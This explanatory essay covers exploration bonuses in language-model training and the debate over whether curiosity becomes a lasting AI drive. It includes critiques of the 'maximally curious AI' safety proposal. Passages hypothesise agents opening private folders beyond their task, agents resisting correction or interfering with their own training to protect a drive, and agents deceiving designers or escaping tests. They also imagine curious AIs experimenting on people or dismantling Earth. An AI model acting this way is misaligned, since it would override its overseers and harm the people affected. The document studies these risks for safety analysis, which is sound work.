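Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement between critics. In PPO, a critic predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The researchers trained several critics on different samples of the model's answers and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. If four critics predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22 before scaling. This resembles the ensembles of Pathak and his co-authors, except that the critics predict the reward instead of the next observation. The critics' disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on unfamiliar problems, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

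Zhang and colleagues found a workable way to count. Each time a state appears, their system tosses 20 coins, scores heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a network f to predict the scores. Nothing can predict a fair coin, so the best the network can do is to output the average of the past tosses for that state. After one visit each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits the square is 1/n on average, which means that

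(1/d) ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/n

where d is the number of coins. The bonus for a whole answer is the square root of the sum of these estimates over its tokens, divided by the answer's length. The square root comes after the sum because uncertainties add up as variances. With a variance of 1 at each of 100 steps, the total uncertainty is 10 before any adjustment for length, not 100.

Their system has to filter the bonus heavily. It keeps only the highest values in each answer, and only where they occur across several neighbouring tokens. It also removes bonuses for pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters, which are novel but don't help solve the problem.

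The bonus used by Tuyls and colleagues comes from the model's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. They average these over an answer to get a list h, and the bonus is

hᵀ (λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ h

where the sum runs over all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. This works like a count of directions. Suppose that seven answers out of eight have the same h, that the eighth points in a completely different direction, and that all have length 1. With λ close to zero, the seven receive a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth a bonus of about 1. The comparison covers only the current batch, so a method that the model has used a thousand times can still earn a large bonus if it is rare in that batch. It therefore protects variety more than it rewards lifelong novelty.

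With this bonus, Qwen-2.5-7B matched or beat the original model's pass@k at large k, and lost little at small k compared with plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. Its answers were also less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than sharpen that model's distribution, although improbable answers are not necessarily good ones. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied answers from a pool, it helped strong models but had no effect on the weakest ones or made them worse. It also didn't help when they made the model's sampling much more random, possibly because incoherent text also scores as novel.

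Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay for novelty only if the answer is correct:

r_int = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to earlier correct answers), or 0 if the answer is wrong

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. An answer with a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier answer earns a bonus of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.5. The system adds this bonus to the advantage after GRPO has calculated it, so the model can learn to vary its methods even from a group of six correct answers, from which plain GRPO learns nothing. Incorrect answers earn no bonus. But the correctness check covers only the final answer, so in principle a correct solution could earn a bonus for irrelevant text.

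The table gives average scores in percent. The groups used different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Bonus | Model | One answer: without bonus | One answer: with bonus | Pass@k: without bonus | Pass@k: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 50.6 | – | – |
| Disagreement of 16 critics | Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 48.6 | – | – |
| Coin-flip counts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5 | 42.2 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
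| Embedding distance | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 70.6 |

These gains are modest and depend on limiting the bonus's weight. With a constant weight ω, the perplexity bonus gave the same 48.2 percent as no bonus. It worked best when Dai and colleagues kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly. The full version of ExTra also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. Multiplying its novelty weight by five reduced single-answer accuracy from 52.0 to 41.6 percent, well below plain GRPO. In the database task, the count-based bonus raised pass@16 from 82.9 to 85.6 percent, recovering less than a quarter of what GRPO had lost.

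Hu and colleagues also compared three kinds of novelty within the same system. Embedding distance gave a pass@16 of 73.2 percent, compared with 68.2 for counting unusual four-token sequences and 67.9 for surprise under the model's own probabilities. The last two reward unusual wording, which often leaves the reasoning unchanged. Embeddings also required the most computation and, together with the restarts, added more than five minutes to each training step.

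### Unusual text and information about the world

None of these models explored a world as the earlier agents did. An agent in a maze can't predict what is behind a door, but when a language model adds a word to a solution, the result is always the old text plus that word. Zhang and colleagues rely on this predictability in their method. A new solution can show whether an approach earns reward, but not how anything outside the text behaves.

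The difference between varied text and new information matters once a model can act. A model asked to fix a faulty program might write ten different explanations of the fault. A bonus for varied text would reward all ten, even though the model would have learned nothing new about the program. Running one test could rule out nine of them, but the bonus would give little reward for this if the command to run it were ordinary text.

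Amayuelas and colleagues object that the perplexity bonus measures novelty in the model's output when it should measure what the model can predict about its environment. The objection applies less clearly to the critics, because they disagree about whether a solution will earn a reward, which the model doesn't control. Even so, the critics predict the score and not how an environment works.

### Five conditions for curiosity

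Amayuelas and colleagues propose that researchers call an agent based on a language model curious only if it meets four conditions, with a fifth for agents that set their own questions:

1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
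4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text that the model can take into account at one time.
5. In open-ended work, it decides for itself what to investigate.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a new material. One experiment would give the same result under both hypotheses, and another would give opposite results. An agent that meets the conditions would predict this, run the second experiment and use the result to choose the next one. An agent that merely generated many ideas and tested them in any order would often waste time on the first experiment.

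They conclude that current agents explore "stochastically". Making a model's choices more random, searching through many lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes the model's output but not its weights, so the rule by which it turns context into text stays the same. Memory is not enough either. Voyager, for example, stores programs that have worked and retrieves them for similar tasks, but it doesn't choose actions for the information they would provide.

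WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and uses its prediction errors to choose actions. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis by prompting it before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search when that belief changes a lot. People supply WorldLLM's space of hypotheses and AutoDiscovery's data, so neither system invents its problems entirely on its own.

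The main counterargument is that a model can learn without changing its weights. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar code in its context, it may predict the next one correctly. One theory treats this in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which each example shifts the model toward the explanation that best fits all the examples. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it doesn't satisfy the third by itself, because the task still determines what the model does, and that it doesn't satisfy the fourth, because the model loses what it has learned when the examples leave its context.

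There is little evidence on the third condition. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Eric Elmoznino and others, who trained a policy to choose whatever most improved the predictions of a fixed in-context learner. This worked only when the policy's actions didn't change the environment. They also cite Leon Engländer and others, who reported in 2026 that language-model agents come across useful information in their environment but fail to act on it.

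The fourth condition seems too strict for a definition. A person who investigated a fault all afternoon and forgot everything overnight would still have been curious that afternoon. Persistence affects how useful an agent's curiosity is, but it doesn't distinguish investigation from random trial.

Amayuelas and colleagues are also less firm about agents whose inner workings are unknown. They conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in these agents, and they suggest behavioural tests. To meet the third condition, an agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are equally good for its task, and the preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic signal. A model trained only on task success could pass the first part of this test because gathering information has usually helped it succeed, but researchers could not carry out the second part because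 the model has no separate signal to remove.

Even meeting the conditions would not show that an agent has a curiosity drive, because they concern how it investigates, not whether it values the answer for its own sake. An agent could meet the first four and still stop investigating as soon as it found the fault in a program.

### Training models to find things out

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues taught a language model to gather information without an exploration bonus. They wrote ten groups of text tasks in which the model must discover something hidden, including twenty questions, Battleship, a murder mystery and a set of slot machines. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually made 20 attempts at each task. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that failed or took much longer, and trained the model to prefer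 the first.

Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the model's average success rate by 47 percent of its original value. Some of the skill carried over to new kinds of task. After training on only the other nine groups of tasks, the model picked the best slot machine 62 percent of the time, up from 42 percent. But it hardly improved on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, when the researchers left that game out of training.

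Tajwar and colleagues call the result curiosity but distinguish it from intrinsic motivation. They want the model to gather only the information the task requires, and the preference for fewer turns penalises unnecessary questions. This is instrumental information-seeking, like that of the recurrent networks in the previous section, which learned to explore because exploring earned more reward.

Another approach is to reward each question for the information it yields. Suppose the hidden answer is one of 1,024 equally likely words. A question that splits them in half yields 1 bit, while asking about a single word yields about 0.01 bits on average. Rewarding each question would therefore distinguish good questions from poor ones, which a reward based only on the conversation's outcome can't do. Training would still need a penalty for extra turns or a discount factor below 1, because otherwise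 a model that found the word in ten questions would receive the same total reward, 10 bits, as one that took a hundred.

How long an information reward lasts depends on what counts as information. If the reward covers only information about the hidden word, it runs out once the model knows the word. A reward for learning anything about the environment would continue after the task was finished, as long as there were more files to open or more people to question, so it would give the model much more practice at looking beyond its task.

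### Curiosity as a character trait

Developers can also train curiosity as part of a model's personality. *Claude's Character* (2024) lists curiosity among the traits Anthropic wanted its Claude models to have. To train such traits, Anthropic had the model write messages relevant to a trait, write several replies consistent with the trait, and rank the replies by how well they fit it. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings and used it to guide Claude's training. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic intends for Claude, also includes curiosity.

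This reward differs from an exploration bonus because it depends on how a reply reads, not on what the model has learned. A model can express interest in a user's question about beetles without looking anything up. The training might also make the model investigate more when it has tools, since the text it learned from describes curious people investigating things, but conversations alone aren't enough to establish whether it does.

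Outsiders know little about whether developers train the most capable models with exploration bonuses. DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, describes rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no bonus for novelty. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not normally publish the full reward formulas for their frontier models. The experiments with bonuses used open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems, which gave the models nothing to investigate outside the text. These experiments show that a developer could add such a bonus to ordinary training, but not how it would affect a model with access to files, tools and the internet.

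## 2008–2026: the argument over whether exploration pressure becomes a lasting drive

Both sides of this argument agree that a capable agent will look for information, because more information makes almost any goal easier to reach. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI system able to change its own software has strong reasons to look for improvements, since their benefits last. It has to understand how it works to find them, so he concludes that almost all such systems will have "drives" towards self-knowledge and self-improvement. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), likewise says that better knowledge helps with most final goals, though not every kind of knowledge is useful to every agent. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this line of thought foundational to work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their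 designers intend.

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear unless designers counteract it. An agent can have that tendency without caring about knowledge. Whether it would also have a curiosity drive, and so value information for its own sake, is a separate question.

### The private folder

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and the repair is worth 10. The fault is equally likely to be in either of two modules, and the agent has time to rewrite only one. If it guesses, it can expect 5. A log file shows which module failed, so after reading it the agent can expect 10. Decision theorists call the difference, here 5, the value of information. Reading the log takes time and effort worth 1, so it is worthwhile.

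The same computer holds a private folder unrelated to the bug. Opening it also carries a penalty of 1. The agent would make the same repair whatever the folder contained, so the value of information is 0 and a purely instrumental agent does not open it. An agent that also values anything new at 3 opens it.

| | Value to the task | Cost | Total for the instrumental agent | Total with a drive worth 3 |
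|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Private folder | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Both agents read the log, so they differ only in how they treat the folder. The number of bits doesn't help here, because the folder might hold thousands of letters and the log a single line. The folder would then probably score far higher on Lindley's measure.

Opening the folder wouldn't prove that an agent has a drive. If there were no log, and an instrumental agent thought there was a 40 percent chance that the folder identified the faulty module, looking would be worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, enough to justify opening it. The instrumental agent will read anything that helps enough, unless its designers penalize intrusion, so leaving the folder alone isn't a sign that it respects privacy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe through the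 subgoals that serve it. The drive adds a reason to look that remains after the bug is fixed, when neither the folder nor the log is of any use.

### If the bonus stays on

The simplest way to give an agent a lasting drive to explore is to build it in. Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, considers a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does, starting with almost no knowledge and learning for as long as it runs. Its designers write a reward function that serves the same role as innate drives such as hunger. If that function includes a term for curiosity, the agent stays curious for as long as the term is there.

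Byrnes thinks designers will probably need the curiosity term at first. An experienced agent trying to invent a better solar cell can look for surprises because it has learned that they often lead to better designs. An agent that has just started to learn doesn't know what a solar cell is or which facts would help, so something has to push it to find out about the world in general.

Later the same term becomes a danger, because the agent may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. In Byrnes's extreme example, an agent fascinated by patterns in the digits of π covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. Whether this could happen depends on the kind of curiosity. Under Schmidhuber's compression measure, the agent loses interest in π once it has the short program that produces the digits. But if an agent valued surprise and its predictor couldn't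 learn that program, it would find each new digit about as interesting as the last.

The obvious solution is to switch off the curiosity term once the agent can manage without it. Byrnes agrees, and expects this would eventually make the agent more capable by removing distractions. He considers the problem less serious than other parts of alignment, where he sees no plan at all, but he worries about the timing. Designers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, training many versions that lose the term at different points. Some of those versions might be capable of deceiving their designers or escaping from the tests. Fading the bonus too late in an Atari game wastes training time, but with agents like these it could leave designers unable to correct them safely.

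There may be no safe time to remove the exploration bonus. The agent must plan well enough to seek useful information without the bonus, but not well enough to foresee that its designers will remove it and to stop them. Both abilities depend on planning ahead with a good model of the world, so the interval between them could be short. Byrnes hopes that a capable agent would by then want its designers to be able to correct it, which would make the interval matter less. But he also thinks that nobody yet knows how to give an agent that motive reliably.

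Some researchers want agents that run on intrinsic reward throughout their lives. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, starts from the observation that nature gives organisms no reward function, so evolution must have produced some intrinsic preferences. Its goal is to find rewards that an agent could compute from its own observations in any environment. The agenda acknowledges that existing candidates have characteristic failures and suggests that combining them may offset some of those failures.

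### If the bonus ends but the values remain

Switching off a reward doesn't erase what the agent learned from it. Byrnes's imagined agent judges plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Many value functions can fit the same history of rewards but give different estimates in new situations. An agent penalised for lying may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Similarly, an agent rewarded for exploring a maze could come to value unfamiliar rooms in that maze or finding things out in general.

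More training might correct the mistake. Suppose a bonus has taught an agent that opening an unfamiliar folder is worth 3. The bonus then ends, and each folder the agent opens is worth 0. If the agent lowers its estimate by a tenth each time, the estimate falls to 2.7, then 2.43, and after 11 folders to 0.94. That is less than the penalty of 1 for opening a folder, so the agent stops opening them.

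But now the estimate stops falling too, because the agent no longer collects evidence about folders. It still values them at 0.94 and will open one whenever doing so has almost no downside. Random exploration would lower the estimate further, but only during training.

The agent also needs suitable examples to correct its estimate. If it encounters no useless folders after the bonus ends, its estimate stays at 3, and if learning then stops, the agent will still have that estimate when it is deployed. Unlike this agent, a language model doesn't store a separate number for each action, so experiments would be needed to find out how quickly it would lose such a preference. The example does show that ending the bonus is not enough, and that later training has to include cases where curiosity doesn't help.

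An agent that is sophisticated enough might also resist the correction. Byrnes thinks an agent that wants to obey the law will probably come to want to keep that desire, because the desire's main effect is to make the agent obey the law. By the same reasoning, an agent that valued discovery would have reason to protect that interest. It might interfere with its own training or avoid experiences that would weaken the interest. Such resistance requires an agent that understands how its training works and can influence it, while the leftover preference for cheap folders requires neither.

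### If training rewards only the task

A drive could conceivably develop without any exploration bonus. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes intrinsification, in which something first pursued as a means comes to be pursued as an end. Its main example is money. People are not born wanting money, but having it coincides with getting what they want so often that the brain comes to associate the two. Many people keep accumulating money without planning to buy anything, and experiments suggest that receiving it can activate the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes do.

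Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever tends to precede reward, so Hendrycks and colleagues think the same could happen to an AI agent. They call this part of their work speculative, and they apply the idea to power, not knowledge. The idea extends naturally to knowledge, though, because an agent that investigates before it acts usually does better, whatever the task.

The habit might form through GRPO, the language-model training method in the previous section. Suppose a model reads ten files in each attempt at a coding task and only two of them matter. GRPO gives the whole attempt one score, so a success makes all ten readings more probable. Over many attempts, the effect on the eight useless files mostly cancels out, because the model reads them as often when it fails as when it succeeds. But the same network weights produce all of these readings, so training that makes the model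 more likely to open the useful files may also make it more likely to open unfamiliar files of all kinds. A penalty for each step would counteract this, as would Tajwar and colleagues' preference for attempts that succeed in fewer turns.

Exploration pressure at first produces only a habit. An agent with a habit reads the file in front of it, while an agent with a drive would also plan how to reach files it can't yet open, and would give something up to read them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide and seek. The hiders received reward only for staying hidden, yet learned to build shelters out of the objects around them. This is good evidence that training on one goal can produce elaborate ways of achieving it. To find out whether the hiders had come to value building, researchers would have to see whether they kept building when there was nobody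 to hide from.

The history of psychology gives some reason to doubt that exploration pressure becomes a lasting drive. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, most psychologists gave up an influential theory that animals explore because exploring has led to food or safety in the past. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned the connection. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward normally loses its power unless the pairing continues. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is innate and a product of evolution. The example of money doesn't settle the matter for Hendrycks and colleagues either, because money can still buy things, so its pairing with other rewards continues.

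### A search that rewarded opening boxes

Singh and colleagues then tested how such a drive could get built in. They put a simulated animal on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it on the step right after opening the box. An open box had a 10 percent chance of closing again at each step. The animal's fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success, was the number of times it ate.

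The animal learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its reward didn't have to be food. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each one gave a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, and the researchers looked for the one that led the animal to eat most over a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The table compares the best reward function they found with the best of those that depended only on whether the animal had just eaten:

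| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

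The best reward function rewards the animal for opening boxes, although opening a box raises fitness only if the animal then eats. In a harder version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the animal spent those first 10,000 steps running between them. When the food arrived, it already knew how to reach and open the boxes, and it ate more than an animal rewarded only for eating. Some other reward functions made the animal open boxes even more often, but then it often didn't stop to eat.

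Here, selection for one result clearly produced a reward for something else. This is weaker evidence that training would give a neural network a curiosity drive. The search chose among reward functions that the researchers had written in advance, and each animal's reward was then fixed for life. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and has no separate step that selects a reward. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, also notes that this nearly exhaustive kind of search is very slow. A closer parallel would be a recurrent network that learns how to explore over many tasks, as in RL², but even there nobody gives the network an internal reward.

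The animal isn't really curious, either. It receives the same reward for opening a box the thousandth time, when there is nothing left to find out, as it did the first time. It needs the reward partly because it is a simple learner that keeps a table of values and can't plan. An agent that knew food was coming would practise opening boxes without that reward.

### Doing the same work without a drive

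That last point is close to the main argument against a lasting drive, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are replying to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would share human emotions and values, including the hope that a curious AI would spare humans. They expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to be dangerous without curiosity, so they don't mean their argument to be reassuring.

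Skeptics of a lasting drive accept that an AI that never investigated anything would do badly. But it doesn't follow that the AI must enjoy discovery, because it can estimate what a piece of information would be worth and seek it on that basis. A Bayes-optimal slot machine player already works this way, trying an unknown machine only while the result can still guide later choices.

This seems to leave out cases where nobody could have calculated the benefit, such as when a person notices an odd patch of earth, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human curiosity is selective even here. People investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, take a mild interest in a discoloured patch of ground, and don't wake up wondering whether their hand is still attached. Evolution shaped those instincts according to what had tended to be useful. An AI could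 study the same record, conclude that some kinds of oddity often turn out to matter, and set aside time to investigate them. It could also revise this policy much faster than evolution revises an instinct.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human curiosity doesn't work very well. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, and many students find the far more useful physics of lightning dull. A curiosity drive also leads to distractions such as pointless puzzles. They therefore think a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information, and that one that began with a curiosity drive might well replace it.

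Another example shows how much an agent could explore without a drive for novelty. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and can't work out the recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then eat the best one forever. Someone who watched only the first million years could easily conclude that it loved novelty.

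Neural networks may need curiosity even less than animals do. A young animal can't inherit what its parents learned, so it has to learn about the world within one life. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, and many copies can pool their experience. The copies can also explore as a group even if none explores individually. If one explanation of a fault has a 70 percent probability and another has 30 percent, 70 of 100 copies could act as if the first were certain and the other 30 as if the second were. A model that learns from all of them would learn which explanation is right, even though no copy had tried to gather information. Networks also learn from huge records of what people have tried, including many attempts not worth repeating.

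On this view, curiosity is a skill that appears only when it raises reward. For that to happen, the environment must contain something useful to learn, and the agent must remember what it finds and last long enough to use it. Plants meet hardly any of these conditions and show no curiosity. If the conditions hold in training, an agent may learn to investigate efficiently without valuing the answers for their own sake.

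These arguments show convincingly that a capable agent doesn't need a curiosity drive, but they are less convincing that training wouldn't produce one anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an agent that already calculates the value of information would add a pleasant feeling to the process, and compare this to a person taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The comparison works for an agent deciding whether to adopt a drive, but an agent makes no such decision when training installs the drive through a bonus or a badly generalised habit.

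Agents can't calculate the value of exploring exactly in any complicated environment, so they need shortcuts. Kolter and Ng used a bonus for trying things the agent had rarely tried, which is close to what people call curiosity. A shortcut need not become a goal in itself, since an agent can drop a rule of thumb when it plainly doesn't apply, but training might not teach it to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They write that large language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. In a footnote, they add that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. They are more confident that these wouldn't closely resemble human curiosity, but an agent without anything like that emotion could still open every private folder it found.

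### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Byrnes is thinking of an agent that starts with no knowledge, so it needs a push to learn, and that push stays in its design unless someone removes it. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly describing a superintelligence that can examine and rewrite itself. Today's language models fit neither description. They start reinforcement learning already knowing a great deal about which facts tend to be useful, which weakens the case for giving them an exploration bonus. Byrnes argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that nobody should draw conclusions from them about agents that learn mainly from reward.

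They also make different assumptions about when learning stops. Hendrycks and colleagues say that goals can drift if agents keep adapting after training, as they expect useful agents to do. This condition seems too narrow for intrinsification, because the association between information and reward could form during training, and ending training would then preserve it. An agent that is still learning could acquire a drive through new successes or lose one when exploring no longer brings reward. The outcome depends on whether useless investigation reduces reward in its environment.

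The sharpest disagreement is over whether a capable agent would discard a drive that wastes its time. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that every agent has limited resources and gets more of what it wants by using them well. Omohundro argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions (what they ultimately value) from modification. The two claims are compatible, because an agent could discard curiosity that is only a means to its goals and still protect curiosity that is itself a goal.

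Suppose the bug-fixing agent expects to come across 100 irrelevant folders and loses 1 point for each one it opens. If it opens folders only from habit, it will lose 100 points and gain nothing, so it should get rid of the habit if it can. If it values the contents at 3 points each, opening them all is worth 100 × (3 − 1) = 200 points by its present values, and removing the drive would lose those 200 points. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI that wants only titanium cubes. They argue that it would refuse to become an AI that wants happiness because there would then be fewer cubes, even though it would be glad of the change afterwards. For the same reason, an agent that valued discovery would refuse to stop valuing it.

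An agent might still remove its curiosity drive if it had other wishes about what to want, like a smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes. Byrnes thinks that such conflicts in people nearly always involve pride or shame about how others see them, which an AI may not have. Pressure towards efficiency would still change how the agent pursued its goal, but not the goal itself. For example, an agent that wanted to know what was in every folder could give up an inefficient instinct to explore and calculate the most efficient way to open them all.

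## 2023–2026: the proposal that a maximally curious AI would be safe

Elon Musk has proposed deliberately giving AI systems a curiosity drive because he thinks it would protect people. In April 2023 he announced "TruthGPT", a planned rival to ChatGPT that would try to understand the nature of the universe. According to The Decoder (2023), he reasoned that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humanity is an interesting part of the universe. He argued that people similarly respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them.

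Musk repeated the argument that July, when he introduced his company xAI in a live discussion on Twitter. As Fortune (2023) reports, he said that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting, all together, than humanity. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which would require judgement calls. At its strongest, his case has four steps:

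1. People may be unable to control a superintelligence, so it needs a goal of its own that protects them.
2. Any moral code that developers choose will favour some people's values over others', and a mistake in it could be disastrous.
3. The goal of understanding the universe doesn't take sides in this way.
4. Humanity is the most interesting thing anyone has found in the universe, so an AI with this goal would keep it.

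Musk also said in the discussion that he had seen no evidence of aliens and that consciousness might be extremely rare. This strengthens the fourth step, because an AI that destroyed humanity might never find another civilisation to study.

### Schmidhuber on curious machines and life

Schmidhuber has long held a related view, but he expects AIs' interest in people to fade. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he wrote that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most will care more about opportunities in space. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), he said that AIs will want to understand life and their own origins completely, and added, "Once they understand it, they lose interest." In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he again predicted that AI scientists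 would be very interested in how they emerged from human civilisation.

The programme's summary of a podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), contains the stronger claim that such AIs will be motivated to protect life. But in the 2018 interview, Schmidhuber himself spoke of "protection through lack of interest", which is almost the opposite of Musk's argument.

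He expects indifference to be harmless because nearly all resources are beyond Earth. The rest of the solar system receives about 2 billion times as much sunlight as Earth, so he argues that AIs that want to build more machines will leave. In an interview with the consultancy BCG, he said that people don't set out to kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. He made the same point about frogs in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), but conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

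The concession matters because builders who have nothing against ants still pour concrete over their nests. AIs that collected most of the Sun's light could leave Earth its share by giving up less than a billionth of the total, so even a slight preference for people's survival would be enough to save them. But an AI with no interest in people wouldn't have that preference. The first such AIs would also start out on Earth, where they would compete with people for land and power stations.

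### Studying people without being kind to them

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. He argues that a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or keep people in tanks to see how they react to being poked.

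Curiosity can even give an AI a reason to do harm, because experiments often reveal more than observation. Suppose an AI considers it equally likely that the people of a town would share their food in a famine or fight over it. Watching the town while it is well fed gives the same result either way, so it yields no information, whereas causing a famine would reveal the answer and yield 1 bit. The AI might look for records of past famines first, but if these left it in doubt, it would still have a reason to cause one.

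A defender can answer that experiments disturb what they measure, so an AI needs free people to learn how free people live, as a field biologist needs wild chimpanzees. This is a good reason to leave some people alone, but not all of them. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer for comparison. An equal split gives the most precise comparison if individual reactions vary equally in both groups. An AI studying the effects of starvation on 1,000 people would therefore starve 500 to get the best estimate. If it starved only 10, the variance of its estimate would be about 25 times as large.

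The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. People haven't exterminated chimpanzees, but they have cleared much of their forest and used them in medical experiments. Where people do protect them, sympathy and law are major reasons.

### Are free people worth the resources?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another of their online supplements. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. Alexander similarly suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on.

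The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful. Suppose each doubling of an AI's resources adds one unit of knowledge. Expanding from Earth's sunlight to 2 billion times as much then adds about 31 units, and taking Earth's sunlight as well adds less than a billionth of a unit. People would be worth keeping if they could teach the AI more than that. If knowledge instead grows in proportion to resources, people would have to teach the AI as much as computers running on the same energy could, which seems unlikely.

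The favourable case also assumes that the AI has already expanded into space. A new superintelligence would have only Earth's resources, and people use a large part of them. Even after it expanded, the fact that people need relatively few resources would make it easy to keep them alive but would not protect their freedom, since an experiment on a town need not use more energy than the town already does.

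Musk's point about rarity is the best reply here. Nobody can rerun human history, and an AI can't know in advance which questions it will later want to ask about it. A careful scientist wouldn't destroy the only known specimen, but might well freeze it. Detailed scans or a small captive population would preserve most of the evidence, so the AI would leave humanity alone only if it valued the evidence that would be lost more than everything it could learn by using the resources differently.

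### Which reward would it need?

"Maximally curious" could refer to any of the rewards in the earlier sections. An agent that does whatever earns it the most reward would treat people differently depending on which one it was given.

A summary of the launch discussion in *Elon Musk Announces xAI* describes an AI that minimises the error between what it thinks is true and what is true. If this were literally the AI's reward, people would reduce it because they are hard to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent minimised its errors by showing itself the same observation forever. Alexander gives a more violent example, an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain it knew everything about what was left.

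Under a novelty reward, the result depends on how the AI groups what it sees. If it counts people as one kind of thing and the bonus is 1/√n, the bonus for the eight-billionth person is about 1/89,000 of the bonus for the first. If it treats every arrangement of atoms as different, people are always new, but so is a heap of gravel each time someone stirs it. Between these extremes, the AI would have reason to make creatures that have never existed. Alexander asks whether, after a thousand years of studying human happiness, it would replace people with intelligent lizards.

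Rewarding an AI for surprise brings back the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent seeks out random noise because it can't predict it. Even if people never became fully predictable, they might come to surprise the AI less than a fair coin does. The AI could then get more reward from coin flips, without having to keep people fed.

Learning progress is the most promising of these rewards for the proposal, because people are complicated but partly predictable. However, the reward fades. Suppose an AI learns 1,000 units from people in the first year and the amount halves each year after that, while taking Earth apart to build a particle accelerator would let it learn 10 units a year. In the eighth year it would learn only 7.8 units from people, so the accelerator would earn it more reward.

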